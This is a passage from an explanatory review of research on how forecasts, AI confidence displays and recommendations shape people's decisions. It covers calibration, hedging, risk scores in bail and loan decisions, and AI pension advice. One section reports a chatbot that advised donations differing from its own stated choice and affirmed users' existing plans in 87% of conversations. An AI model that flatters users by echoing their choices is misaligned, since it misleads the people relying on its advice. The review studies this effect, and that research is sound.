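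25*h* + 5(1 − *h*) > 16.7,

that is, if *h* is more than about 58%.

*More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) used a task similar to the salting game to find out what weights people use. Participants managed a Red Cross budget and decided each night whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000, and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so the threshold for sending them was a 20% chance of a freeze. Some participants saw a curve for every forecast, while others saw a "p-box", which shows only the outer edges of the whole set of curves.

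With either chart, participants gave more weight to the worst forecast than to the best when the forecasts were evenly spread. In a second experiment, most of the forecast curves were bunched near one edge. Participants mainly followed the bunch and tended to discount a forecast that looked like an outlier, though on average they still leaned towards caution. A p-box hides the bunching, so it can't lead readers to dismiss an outlier.

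The choice of chart could therefore decide whether a road gets salt. If nine models put the chance of a freeze near 8% and one puts it at 30%, a manager who sees all ten curves may dismiss the tenth, while one who sees only the edges of the range may salt the road. Neither manager is clearly wrong, because nine models that share a faulty assumption deserve less trust than nine independent ones, and Sarma and colleagues point out that experts disagree on how people should act on conflicting forecasts.

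The lottery experiment with verbal probabilities did not show whether ambiguity aversion would also make people take precautions against an improbable loss. The alpaca task suggests that it can, at least when the ambiguity comes from disagreement between forecasts. The manager would therefore salt at a lower average probability when the apps disagree than when they agree.

### Confidence in an AI's answers

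A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate how confident the model is in an answer, but most users see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence the text leaves out. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

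The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers scored about 0.6. The readers also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. This overestimate could be smaller for current models in everyday use, because the models tested are old and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

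A second experiment varied the wording. Readers were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure". Length also works as an unintended confidence display, since longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its hedges to its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the hedge and the confidence agreed. Participants' estimates became more accurate on average and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer helps only if the person can do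 something about it, such as looking it up or, in the road manager's case, paying for salt.

### Words, steps or whole answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 graduates without medical jobs each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four of them. Participants could follow links in the model's answers or search the web. They all saw the same answers, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays.

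| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.09 |
| A score for each claim and argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.16 |

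Highlighting individual words was meant to warn people of uncertainty, but it raised their agreement with the AI. Agreement was about six percentage points higher than among people who saw no uncertainty, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Perhaps the words without a highlight looked more certain by contrast. A word's probability is also a poor guide to truth, because a model may split probability between two synonyms and assign a high probability to a false date.

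Scores for each argument instead led people to check less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram of arguments let people judge the answer without leaving the page. The diagram may also have looked so thorough that checking seemed unnecessary. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information.

None of the displays changed accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%. The questions were hard enough that checking didn't always help. One participant who described checking everything carefully got half of them right. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word highlights came from the model's probabilities, the other scores came from prompting the model to rate its confidence, and each display used its own kind of chart. The experiment shows that such designs can change behaviour, but not that the level of detail alone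 caused the changes.

### Confidence that rubs off on the user

In the same experiment, a score for the whole answer made people less sure of their own answers without making them agree with the AI less. The nurses and ward managers also lost confidence when they saw uncertainty. Both results fit a broader finding from *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. The effect persisted after the AI was no longer involved, and it left most people with a less accurate sense of how often they were right.

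This matters for later decisions because confident people are less likely to take advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first and then saw the AI's prediction. Each additional point of initial confidence reduced their odds of adopting a conflicting prediction by about 42%. A manager who spends a winter using a tool that displays high confidence could therefore become surer of her own guesses and less willing to accept a correction when she needs one.

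### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of badly calibrated confidence scores. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

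| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence scores were ten points too high or too low, people lost nearly half the benefit of using it. Those who saw inflated scores accepted more wrong suggestions, and those who saw deflated scores rejected more right ones. Only 26% of the first group and 29% of the second correctly described how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy, and most thought the scores were about right.

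Telling people that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated did not significantly improve their overall results. In a second experiment with another 126 participants, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback after each practice question. About three-quarters of people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, and those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But people also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice. They seem to have concluded that the AI was unreliable instead of adjusting for its miscalibrated confidence.

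People can learn from experience to correct for inaccurate confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants repeatedly predict whether an AI would be right. The participants learned to adjust for scores that were consistently too high or too low, but many failed to adjust when the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a likely error. This learning requires a lot of feedback. Chatbot users get it for some questions, but a farmer deciding when to plant gets it about once a year. These experiments imitate accidental errors in confidence scores, but a designer could also exaggerate or understate confidence on purpose.

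### "80% correct" and "20% incorrect"

Some tools report how often they are right overall instead of giving a score for each answer. "80% correct" and "20% incorrect" contain the same information, so choosing between them is another case of framing. In 1988, Levin and Gaeth found that people rated minced beef more highly when it was labelled 75% lean than when it was labelled 25% fat, although the difference shrank once they had tasted it.

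The beef experiment suggests that people would rely on an AI less if told it is "20% incorrect" rather than "80% correct", and that experience with the tool would weaken the effect. Research on people who supervise a faulty AI has led to similar advice to tell users about the risk of error as well as accuracy. There is much less direct evidence on these two wordings than on framing in general, so the size of any effect on AI users is uncertain.

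Relying less on the AI would help some users and hurt others. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who gets 60% of questions right unaided and can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong does best to accept all of them. Each time "20% incorrect" prompts her to substitute her own answer, her chance of being right falls from 80% to 60%. An expert who is right 90% of the time gains from the same prompt. Neither wording helps users find out which answers are wrong, because each gives the same figure for every answer.

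Stating a tool's accuracy can still help people decide whether to use it at all. In the lie-detection experiment of *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who were told how accurate their AI adviser was became four percentage points more accurate than they had been on their own. Those who weren't told relied on the AI more but had no significant gain. The benefit came partly from people with a poor adviser, who avoided losses by relying on it less.

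But users also need to judge their own accuracy. A study by He and Buijsman used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy to people assessing loan applications. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but people still relied on the system too little, perhaps because they overestimated their own ability.

### Accepting more advice and choosing it better

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Kühl, Satzger and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers often confuse how much people rely on an AI with how well they decide. A display can make people accept more or less of the AI's advice regardless of whether it is right, or it can help them accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

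In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that was right 75% of the time, through interfaces that showed different amounts of detail. With one interface, they followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. The second group accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Because most of the advice was right, its final accuracy works out at about 67%, compared with 62% for the first group. Both groups would have reached 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

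Accepting advice that turns out to be wrong isn't always a mistake, though. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes misjudging the chance that the AI is right from choosing badly given that judgement. A person who reasonably believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and has nothing better, should accept it, even though one in five such decisions will turn out badly, like a false alarm in the salting game.

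The clearest evidence that a display can improve people's choices comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). An AI model had to pick out and place puzzle pieces that a human partner described. The partner knew the target pattern but couldn't see the AI's pieces. In the main experiment, 210 people read records of these exchanges and said whether they would accept each move or intervene. The AI had chosen the right piece in only about 36% of the moves.

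| What readers saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.7 |

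Readers of the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often repeated the partner's vague description, such as "the pink piece", which gave readers nothing to compare with the target. When the messages described the piece precisely, readers accepted far fewer wrong moves without rejecting more right ones. Hedges helped further when the researchers added them to moves they already knew were wrong.

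No real system can do that, so the fourth row matters most for designers. In that row, hedges appeared whenever the model's uncertainty was high, which was on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. People accepted those 13 right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw only the description. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is weaker than the table suggests, because the fall in the difference from 21.5 to 9.9 points could be due to chance. But these hedges clearly brought none of the benefit of the well-placed ones.

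This seems to conflict with the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, in which hedges matched to the model's confidence helped. The quality of the confidence scores probably explains the difference. In the simulation, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of at least 0.75, while on the puzzle moves the AUC was 0.5, no better than chance. Good calibration wouldn't have been enough, because a system that is right 70% of the time and displays "70%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its scores which answers are more likely to be wrong.

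Current scores fall between those extremes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that models' confidence typically scores 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. Hedging those answers would be less drastic than withholding them, but it would still cast doubt on a lot of correct information.

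Displays that people can check for themselves avoid this limit because they do not require the system to detect its own errors. The precise descriptions and the view of the board both worked this way. So did some explanations in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which people answered questions with an AI partner. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. Explanations in general have a poorer record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

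A forecast is harder to check than a puzzle piece because nobody can see tomorrow's temperature, but the road manager can still check what went into it. If she reads "20% chance of a freeze, assuming that the cloud lasts until dawn", she can compare that assumption with the sky. If the cloud has already gone, she has a reason to salt the roads that a confidence score would not have given her.

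## Can a tool change how much risk people accept?

Someone who ignores a tool's advice and turns out to be wrong may have to explain why. To avoid that, a road manager might follow advice to salt on a night when she would otherwise have left the roads unsalted, so the advice would lower her action threshold.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this idea mathematically. They assume that a mistake hurts decision-makers more when they went against a tool's recommendation than when they followed it. Their examples include a judge who hesitates to release a defendant after an algorithm recommends jail, and a doctor who fears the consequences of skipping a recommended test.

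### Mistakes made against advice

The model counts only losses that a better choice would have avoided. Salting a road that stays above freezing wastes $1,000. Failing to salt a road that freezes costs $6,000 instead of $1,000, which is an avoidable loss of $5,000. If the chance of a freeze is *p*, the manager expects to lose 1,000(1 − *p*) by salting and 5,000*p* by leaving the road. She should therefore salt when

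5,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1,000/6,000 = 16.7%,

which is the threshold from the cost-loss rule.

Now suppose the tool recommends salt, and that a freeze on an untreated road would feel worse by an amount *D* because she had ignored the advice. She salts when

(5,000 + *D*)*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1,000/(6,000 + *D*).

If *D* is $5,000, her threshold falls to 1,000/11,000, or 9.1%.

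Advice not to salt has the opposite effect. If she salts anyway and the road stays above freezing, the wasted $1,000 feels worse by an amount *E*. She now salts when

5,000*p* > (1,000 + *E*)(1 − *p*), or *p* > (1,000 + *E*)/(6,000 + *E*).

With an *E* of $1,000, the threshold rises to 2,000/7,000, or 28.6%.

| Advice | Her threshold | If she believes 12% | If she believes 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
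| None | 16.7% | Leaves the road | Salts |
| "Salt" | 9.1% | Salts | Salts |
| "Do not salt" | 28.6% | Leaves the road | Leaves the road |

The beliefs in the table already include anything the manager has learned from the advice. At 12%, salting costs $280 more on average than leaving the road, and at 25% it costs $500 less. A recommendation can therefore improve her decision by giving her information and at the same time worsen it by moving her threshold.

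Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory provides a psychological justification for the penalties of $5,000 and $1,000. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily. McLaughlin and Spiess take the reference point to be the result of following the advice. They show that someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains then behaves exactly as if *D* were $5,000 and *E* were $1,000. A factor of about two is a common estimate in research on loss aversion.

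Institutions can create the same penalties, though often for only one kind of mistake. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice suit. A judge who jails a defendant who would have behaved well faces no penalty, because nobody finds out. In such jobs, advice to be cautious would lower the threshold a lot, but advice to take a risk might hardly raise it.

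The model measures losses from the point of view of the tool's designer, so it treats the manager's extra penalty as a distortion. But if she could lose her job for ignoring the advice, it is sensible for her to take that risk into account. The extra penalty can also improve decisions when her priorities differ from the designer's. For example, a manager who cared too little about accidents would make better decisions from the town's point of view if she were afraid to overrule a recommendation to salt.

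The experiments with simulated decisions give the model limited support. The model predicts that people will follow advice too often, but players in the salting game often overruled sound advice, and so did Bolton and Katok's players when it favoured an exceptional action. However, nobody questioned those players after a bad outcome. The model should fit better where someone reviews bad outcomes, and McLaughlin and Spiess cite evidence from Kentucky that recommendations changed how judges weighed risk in bail decisions.

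### When a tool should withhold its advice

In this model, a recommendation can harm even someone who uses information perfectly, because she faces a penalty if she ignores it and is wrong. Without the penalty, she could ignore it freely, so under Blackwell's theorem it couldn't harm her. The harm is greatest when the decision is close. A manager who is certain that the road will stay clear doesn't fear the penalty, so advice to salt it doesn't affect her.

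Suppose that on some nights the tool puts the chance of a freeze at 20% and recommends salt. The manager can see whether the sky is cloudy, but the tool's forecast doesn't account for this. Half of these nights are cloudy, with a 10% chance of a freeze, and half are clear, with a 30% chance. She would do best to salt only on the clear nights, which costs an average of $800 a night. But the recommendation has lowered her threshold to 9.1%, so she salts on the cloudy nights too and pays $1,000 a night. If the tool gave no advice on these nights, and she understood that this meant a close call, she would return to her usual threshold and save an average of $200 a night.

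On nights when the tool puts the chance at 60%, a little cloud wouldn't change the right decision, so advice to salt does no harm. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose that the tool make recommendations only when its estimate is far from the threshold. They prove that if a neutral "don't know" carries no penalty, some policy of this kind leads to decisions at least as good on average as those of the person or the tool alone.

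Adding a neutral option to a yes-or-no tool helps even if nobody fears overruling it, because three messages can carry more information than two. In one example, where the tool's signal is equally likely to take any value on a scale, the best policy without penalties is to divide the scale into equal thirds. If people are afraid to ignore a "salt" recommendation, both boundaries move so that the tool makes that recommendation less often.

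If a tool already displays a probability such as "20%", adding the label "salt" can only distort the decision in this model, so the designer should drop the label. But a manager may still read a high percentage as an instruction, so McLaughlin and Spiess also consider hiding the percentages near the threshold. If the tool hid everything from 12% to 22%, the manager couldn't tell a 12% night from a 22% night. A manager who felt no pressure to follow the tool would lose information and gain nothing. But McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding a narrow band can do more good than harm for a manager who does feel that pressure.

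All of this depends on how people interpret a missing recommendation. A manager who thinks a blank screen means there's nothing to worry about has in effect been advised not to salt. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show how often people would make that mistake.

### Separating predictions from decisions

Green and Chen tested whether risk scores change the weight people put on risk, using 2,140 American volunteers recruited online. Earlier experiments with law students and judges had found that risk scores changed simulated sentences, but could not show whether the scores had changed participants' estimates of the risk or their tolerance for it.

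About half of the volunteers made decisions about criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest about applications for government home improvement loans. Both tasks required a trade-off. Detaining more defendants prevents some crimes and missed court dates but takes away their liberty. Rejecting more applicants prevents some defaults, but the loans exist to help people on low incomes whom banks turn away.

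In each setting, some participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk for each person, in steps of 10%, with no recommendation. The others saw only a description of the person. Within both groups, three-quarters of participants made decisions about 30 people, and a quarter estimated the risk for 40 people, with a bonus for accuracy. Green and Chen separated deciding from estimating because asking the decision-makers for a number would have made them think about risk whether or not they saw the computer's estimate. They used the participants' average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed.

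The last row of the table gives the risk at which participants would refuse people half the time, estimated from the study's fitted curves. This is a rough measure of their threshold for refusal.

| | Loans, no score | Loans, score | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate of risk | 38.5% | 24.3% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Quality of estimates (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
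| Share rejected or detained | 22.1% | 23.1% | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Estimated risk at which half would be refused | 69% | 52% | 46% | 45% |

The scores made loan applicants look much safer, yet participants rejected about as many as before. When participants estimated a 30% risk of default, their chance of rejecting the applicant rose from 8.7% without the score to 18.8% with it. In Green and Chen's simulation, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the scores had changed only participants' risk estimates, compared with 23.2% when the simulation also included the change in how they weighed risk. By this estimate, greater caution added 8.3 percentage points to the rejection rate and cancelled out the benefit of better predictions.

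In the pretrial setting, the threshold barely moved, but participants responded more strongly to differences in risk. With the score, they were 6.3 points less likely to detain a defendant with an estimated 30% risk and 8.7 points more likely to detain one with an estimated 60% risk. This stronger response might be an improvement if risk were all that mattered, but Black defendants had higher estimated risks on average, so they benefited less. In the simulations, detention fell for both races, but the gap between them was 7.5 points, when it would have been 5.6 points if only the estimates had changed.

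Participants didn't seem to notice any change in themselves. Those who had seen the scores reported the same priorities as those who had not, and were slightly less supportive of basing decisions on risk. Asking people who already use a tool whether it has made them more cautious may therefore reveal very little.

The design's weak point is that it uses one group's risk estimates to stand in for another group's beliefs. Participants who estimated risks could earn a bonus and had to give a number, so they had good reason to copy the score. Participants who made decisions had neither reason to copy it and may have paid less attention to it. If they ignored it completely, they would still have believed that the average loan applicant had about a 38% chance of default, and they would have rejected about 22% of applicants, which is close to what happened. In that case, they would seem more cautious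 only because they had ignored the score.

Another result makes it unlikely that participants ignored the scores completely. The applicants whose estimated risk fell most when participants saw the scores also tended to have the most favourable change in their rejection rate. Since the scores were generally favourable to applicants, even partial use of them should have reduced rejections overall. Rejections did not fall, which is fair evidence that the threshold fell, though perhaps by less than the simulations suggest.

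The pretrial result is more open to doubt. Without a score, people's estimates for the same defendant vary, which weakens the link between their decisions and the average estimate. A score brings the estimates closer together, which could strengthen the link even if nobody weighs risk differently. Green and Chen rule out a related explanation, that the scores made people more confident in their estimates.

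The volunteers were also not judges or loan officers. Green and Chen argue that experiments with laypeople are still informative because professionals show many of the same biases. But they present the study as a way to find problems before a government adopts a tool, and they call for later tests with professionals.

### Simulated returns

A display can also lead people to take more risk by changing what they believe. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared several ways of describing an investment fund. Some participants read its expected return and risk as numbers, and some saw a graph. Others drew possible returns one at a time from a computer simulation, a method called experience sampling. Another group used a "risk tool" that combined the formats. Participants then divided their money between the risky fund and a safe one.

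People who had sampled returns, with or without the rest of the tool, put more money into the risky fund. They also thought it less risky, had more confidence in it and estimated a lower chance of loss.

Suppose a fund returns 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%. If yearly returns are independent, follow a bell curve and add up without compounding, the chance of a loss over five years is about 19%. Few people could work that out from the two numbers. A saver who would invest if the chance of a loss were below 25% might guess 30% and stay out. If she then sees 19 losses in 100 simulated outcomes, she invests. The simulation has corrected her estimate without changing her risk appetite.

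Investors who start with a written description tend to reach similar allocations after several periods of investing, so people who use a simulation may just learn sooner what they would have learned anyway. But a simulation can mislead people who draw too few outcomes. If a fund has a 5% chance of a crash, about 60% of people who sample ten outcomes will see no crash, and some of them may underestimate the danger and invest more.

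Someone who looked only at the amounts invested would wrongly conclude that the simulation had made people bolder. In Green and Chen's study, loan rejections hardly changed, so looking only at them would hide the apparent fall in the threshold.

### Advice about a pension

Language models now give advice about how much risk to take, and two models can disagree widely given the same information. For *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among 11 products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system, and could then revise their choice. A simulation of the final portfolio's returns determined a small bonus, so a riskier portfolio made the bonus less predictable.

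Half of the participants saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 60% in high-risk products, and the other half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o, with 20%. Both models were given the same prompt, and participants knew only that an AI had produced the advice. Each portfolio was its model's most common answer in 100 attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo gave that answer only 32 times and GPT-4o only 16, so a user who asked the same model twice could easily have received different advice.

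Participants' final choices reflected 37% of the difference between the two portfolios (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). This share is called pass-through here.

| Aggressive minus conservative | Difference in the advice | Difference in final portfolios | Pass-through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected annual return | +3.1 points | +1.2 points | 39% |
| Standard deviation of returns | +6.3 points | +2.1 points | 34% |
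| Share in high-risk products | +40 points | +13.7 points | 34% |
| Share in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Number of products held | −3.0 | −0.8 | 28% |

On a pension of 100 million won, the choice of adviser would move almost 14 million won into or out of high-risk products. Yet the groups did not differ detectably in their Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. People who received aggressive advice took more risk and could expect a higher return, but not a better return relative to that risk. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so this comparison doesn't show whether they would have done better without any.

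Most participants treated the advice as one opinion to combine with their own. About 81% revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. Some who resisted may have overrated their own choices. When asked afterwards, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were wrong about this moved less towards the advice, though they may have formed the belief to justify a decision they had already made.

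Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of explanations, but it gives no good evidence for one.

The 37% figure measures a change in the risk people took, which could have several explanations. A participant who put more into the riskiest product after the aggressive advice may have taken the advice as a sign that the product would keep rising, which would be a change in belief even though everyone saw the same table of past returns. Or she may have deferred to the AI about how much risk is sensible in a pension, without feeling more comfortable with risk. Or the recommendation may have become her reference point, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, so that an error felt worse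 if she had departed from it. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed each participant's own forecasts of returns before and after the advice.

The advice also came from models that were current in spring 2024, when the experiment took place. Newer models may recommend different portfolios, and people who have used chatbots for longer may trust them more or less. The 37% is therefore best taken as an estimate for these two portfolios and this group of savers.

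### The risk attitudes of language models

When two language models give different advice, their estimates of the facts may differ, or they may apply different thresholds for acting. If one chatbot advises salting a road and another advises against it, both may have estimated a 12% chance of a freeze. A user who saw only the advice couldn't tell whether the estimates or the thresholds differed.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate the two sources. They had 100 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, fly a simulated drone through uncertain winds, decide how urgently patients needed care, and divide money among investments. In each task, the person or model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made decisions that the researchers sorted into five levels, from most cautious to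 most aggressive.

The researchers then estimated how each participant's decisions varied with the danger they reported. They averaged the decisions across the whole danger scale to give each participant a score from 1 to 5. Participants with higher scores were more willing to take risks at the same perceived danger. The logic is the same as in Green and Chen's experiment, except that here the belief and the decision came from the same participant.

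Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in the triage, investment and drone tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive of the six in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlated only weakly with the other two, and the correlation was not statistically reliable. The perfect agreement among the other five is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.017), but the researchers calculated that p-value after removing the one model that didn't fit. The result supports the paper's title, which claims consistency only for some models.

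Sun and colleagues also found that the models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, and suggested that training on human feedback pushes models towards an average. If so, a very cautious or very bold user might struggle to find a model that shares their outlook. However, six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if training had no such effect.

Sun and colleagues measured what models did when they made the decisions themselves, and a model may advise others differently. Even combined with the pension experiment, their result therefore doesn't show that users adopt about a third of their chatbot's risk attitude. A study of charitable giving contains a clear example of a model whose advice differed from its own choices.

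In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount to participants, it suggested only about £37 on average, almost the same as the £36 that human advisers suggested.

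The conversations had no detectable effect on donations. People who talked to the model gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to another person gave £28.30, and those who received no advice gave £30.40. Yet participants rated the model as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. High ratings for an adviser are therefore poor evidence that the advice changed people's behaviour. A modest effect is still possible, since the results are compatible with the model having reduced donations by up to about £10.

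The study also did not test willingness to take risks. The chance of winning was the same whatever participants decided, so the choice was about generosity. The study still suggests that whether AI advice changes decisions depends partly on how often it agrees with people, since agreement gives them little reason to change their minds. The model affirmed what the user had done or planned in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

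The pension recommendations, in contrast, did not depend on what the participant had chosen first. A cautious saver assigned to the aggressive advice saw a portfolio with 60% in high-risk products. An agreeable chatbot might well have told the same saver that caution was sensible.

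## Do these effects appear with AI forecasts in real workplaces?

Most of the experiments described so far used volunteers who were playing a game or imagining a case. People at work answer for their decisions, usually have other information, and know who or what produced the forecast. The effect of knowing the source is the easiest of these to study, because researchers can keep a forecast the same and change only the name attached to it.

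### Does the label "AI" matter?

In August 2024, researchers asked 1,800 American investors what return they expected over the next year from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The average answer was 8.3%. Everyone then read the same 5% forecast, but researchers told each group that it came from a different source: Goldman Sachs analysts, Goldman Sachs analysts using AI tools, or an AI model. The investors then gave a second estimate, with a €50 prize for each of the five most accurate people.

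Investors shifted their views less towards a forecast when AI had helped to make it, and they found it less credible. In a second experiment, with 600 people, naming ChatGPT instead of a generic AI model didn't help. In a third, another 600 people read the forecast first and found it less credible once they learned that the source was AI. So the AI label seems to lower the weight people give a forecast, which can be enough to change a decision.

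The AI was compared with one of the world's best-known banks, though. In the charitable-giving experiment by Maier and colleagues, where the human advisers were other participants, people rated the AI as more trustworthy. Whether the label helps or hurts probably depends on which human the AI is compared with. The investors also only stated what they expected and didn't buy or sell anything.

A label can also change how much people learn from a forecaster's record. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people 24 records, each a sequence of eight successes or failures. People then said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Every group saw the same records, but some people believed the records showed an AI model's stock-market predictions, some a human forecaster's, and some rolls of dice.

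The researchers compared each record with its opposite, such as six successes with two. This difference affected people's answers most when the forecaster was human, less when it was an AI, and least when the source was dice. A good record, compared with a bad one, therefore helps an AI less than it helps a person. But people reacted similarly to streaks of success by the AI and the human, and feedback about their own performance had similar effects on whether they chose AI or human predictions next. These similarities are some evidence against the idea that people are especially unforgiving of AI mistakes.

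### Recommendations to judges in Kentucky

The clearest field evidence that a recommendation can change decisions comes from American courts, where the forecasting tools are much simpler than modern AI. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must deposit money, called bail, to leave jail before trial. In Kentucky in 2011, a court officer scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using a checklist that included past convictions and missed court dates. The officer then phoned a judge, who could hear whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the score. The judge decided within a few minutes.

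In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate risk (a score of 13 or less). It made no recommendation for scores of 14 or more. The checklist stayed the same, so the law added a recommendation to a prediction that judges could already hear. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change and records of about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

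Before the law, 90% of defendants had low or moderate risk scores, but judges released only about a third of those defendants without bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half. However, the law also required judges to hear the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges hearing the prediction for the first time.

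Albright's most careful estimate compares defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. Before the law, those just below were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without bail, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, so the recommendation contributed at most 6.2 points.

To adjust for judges who had not been hearing the risk levels before the law, Albright compared defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The gap between them was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio suggests that judges had already been hearing the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the effect of the recommendation was 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off for the lenient recommendation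 were released without bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30% to 40%.

The range of 30% to 40% is lower than the 50% that *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports from an earlier version of Albright's paper. The range also leaves out sampling error, which could be large because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

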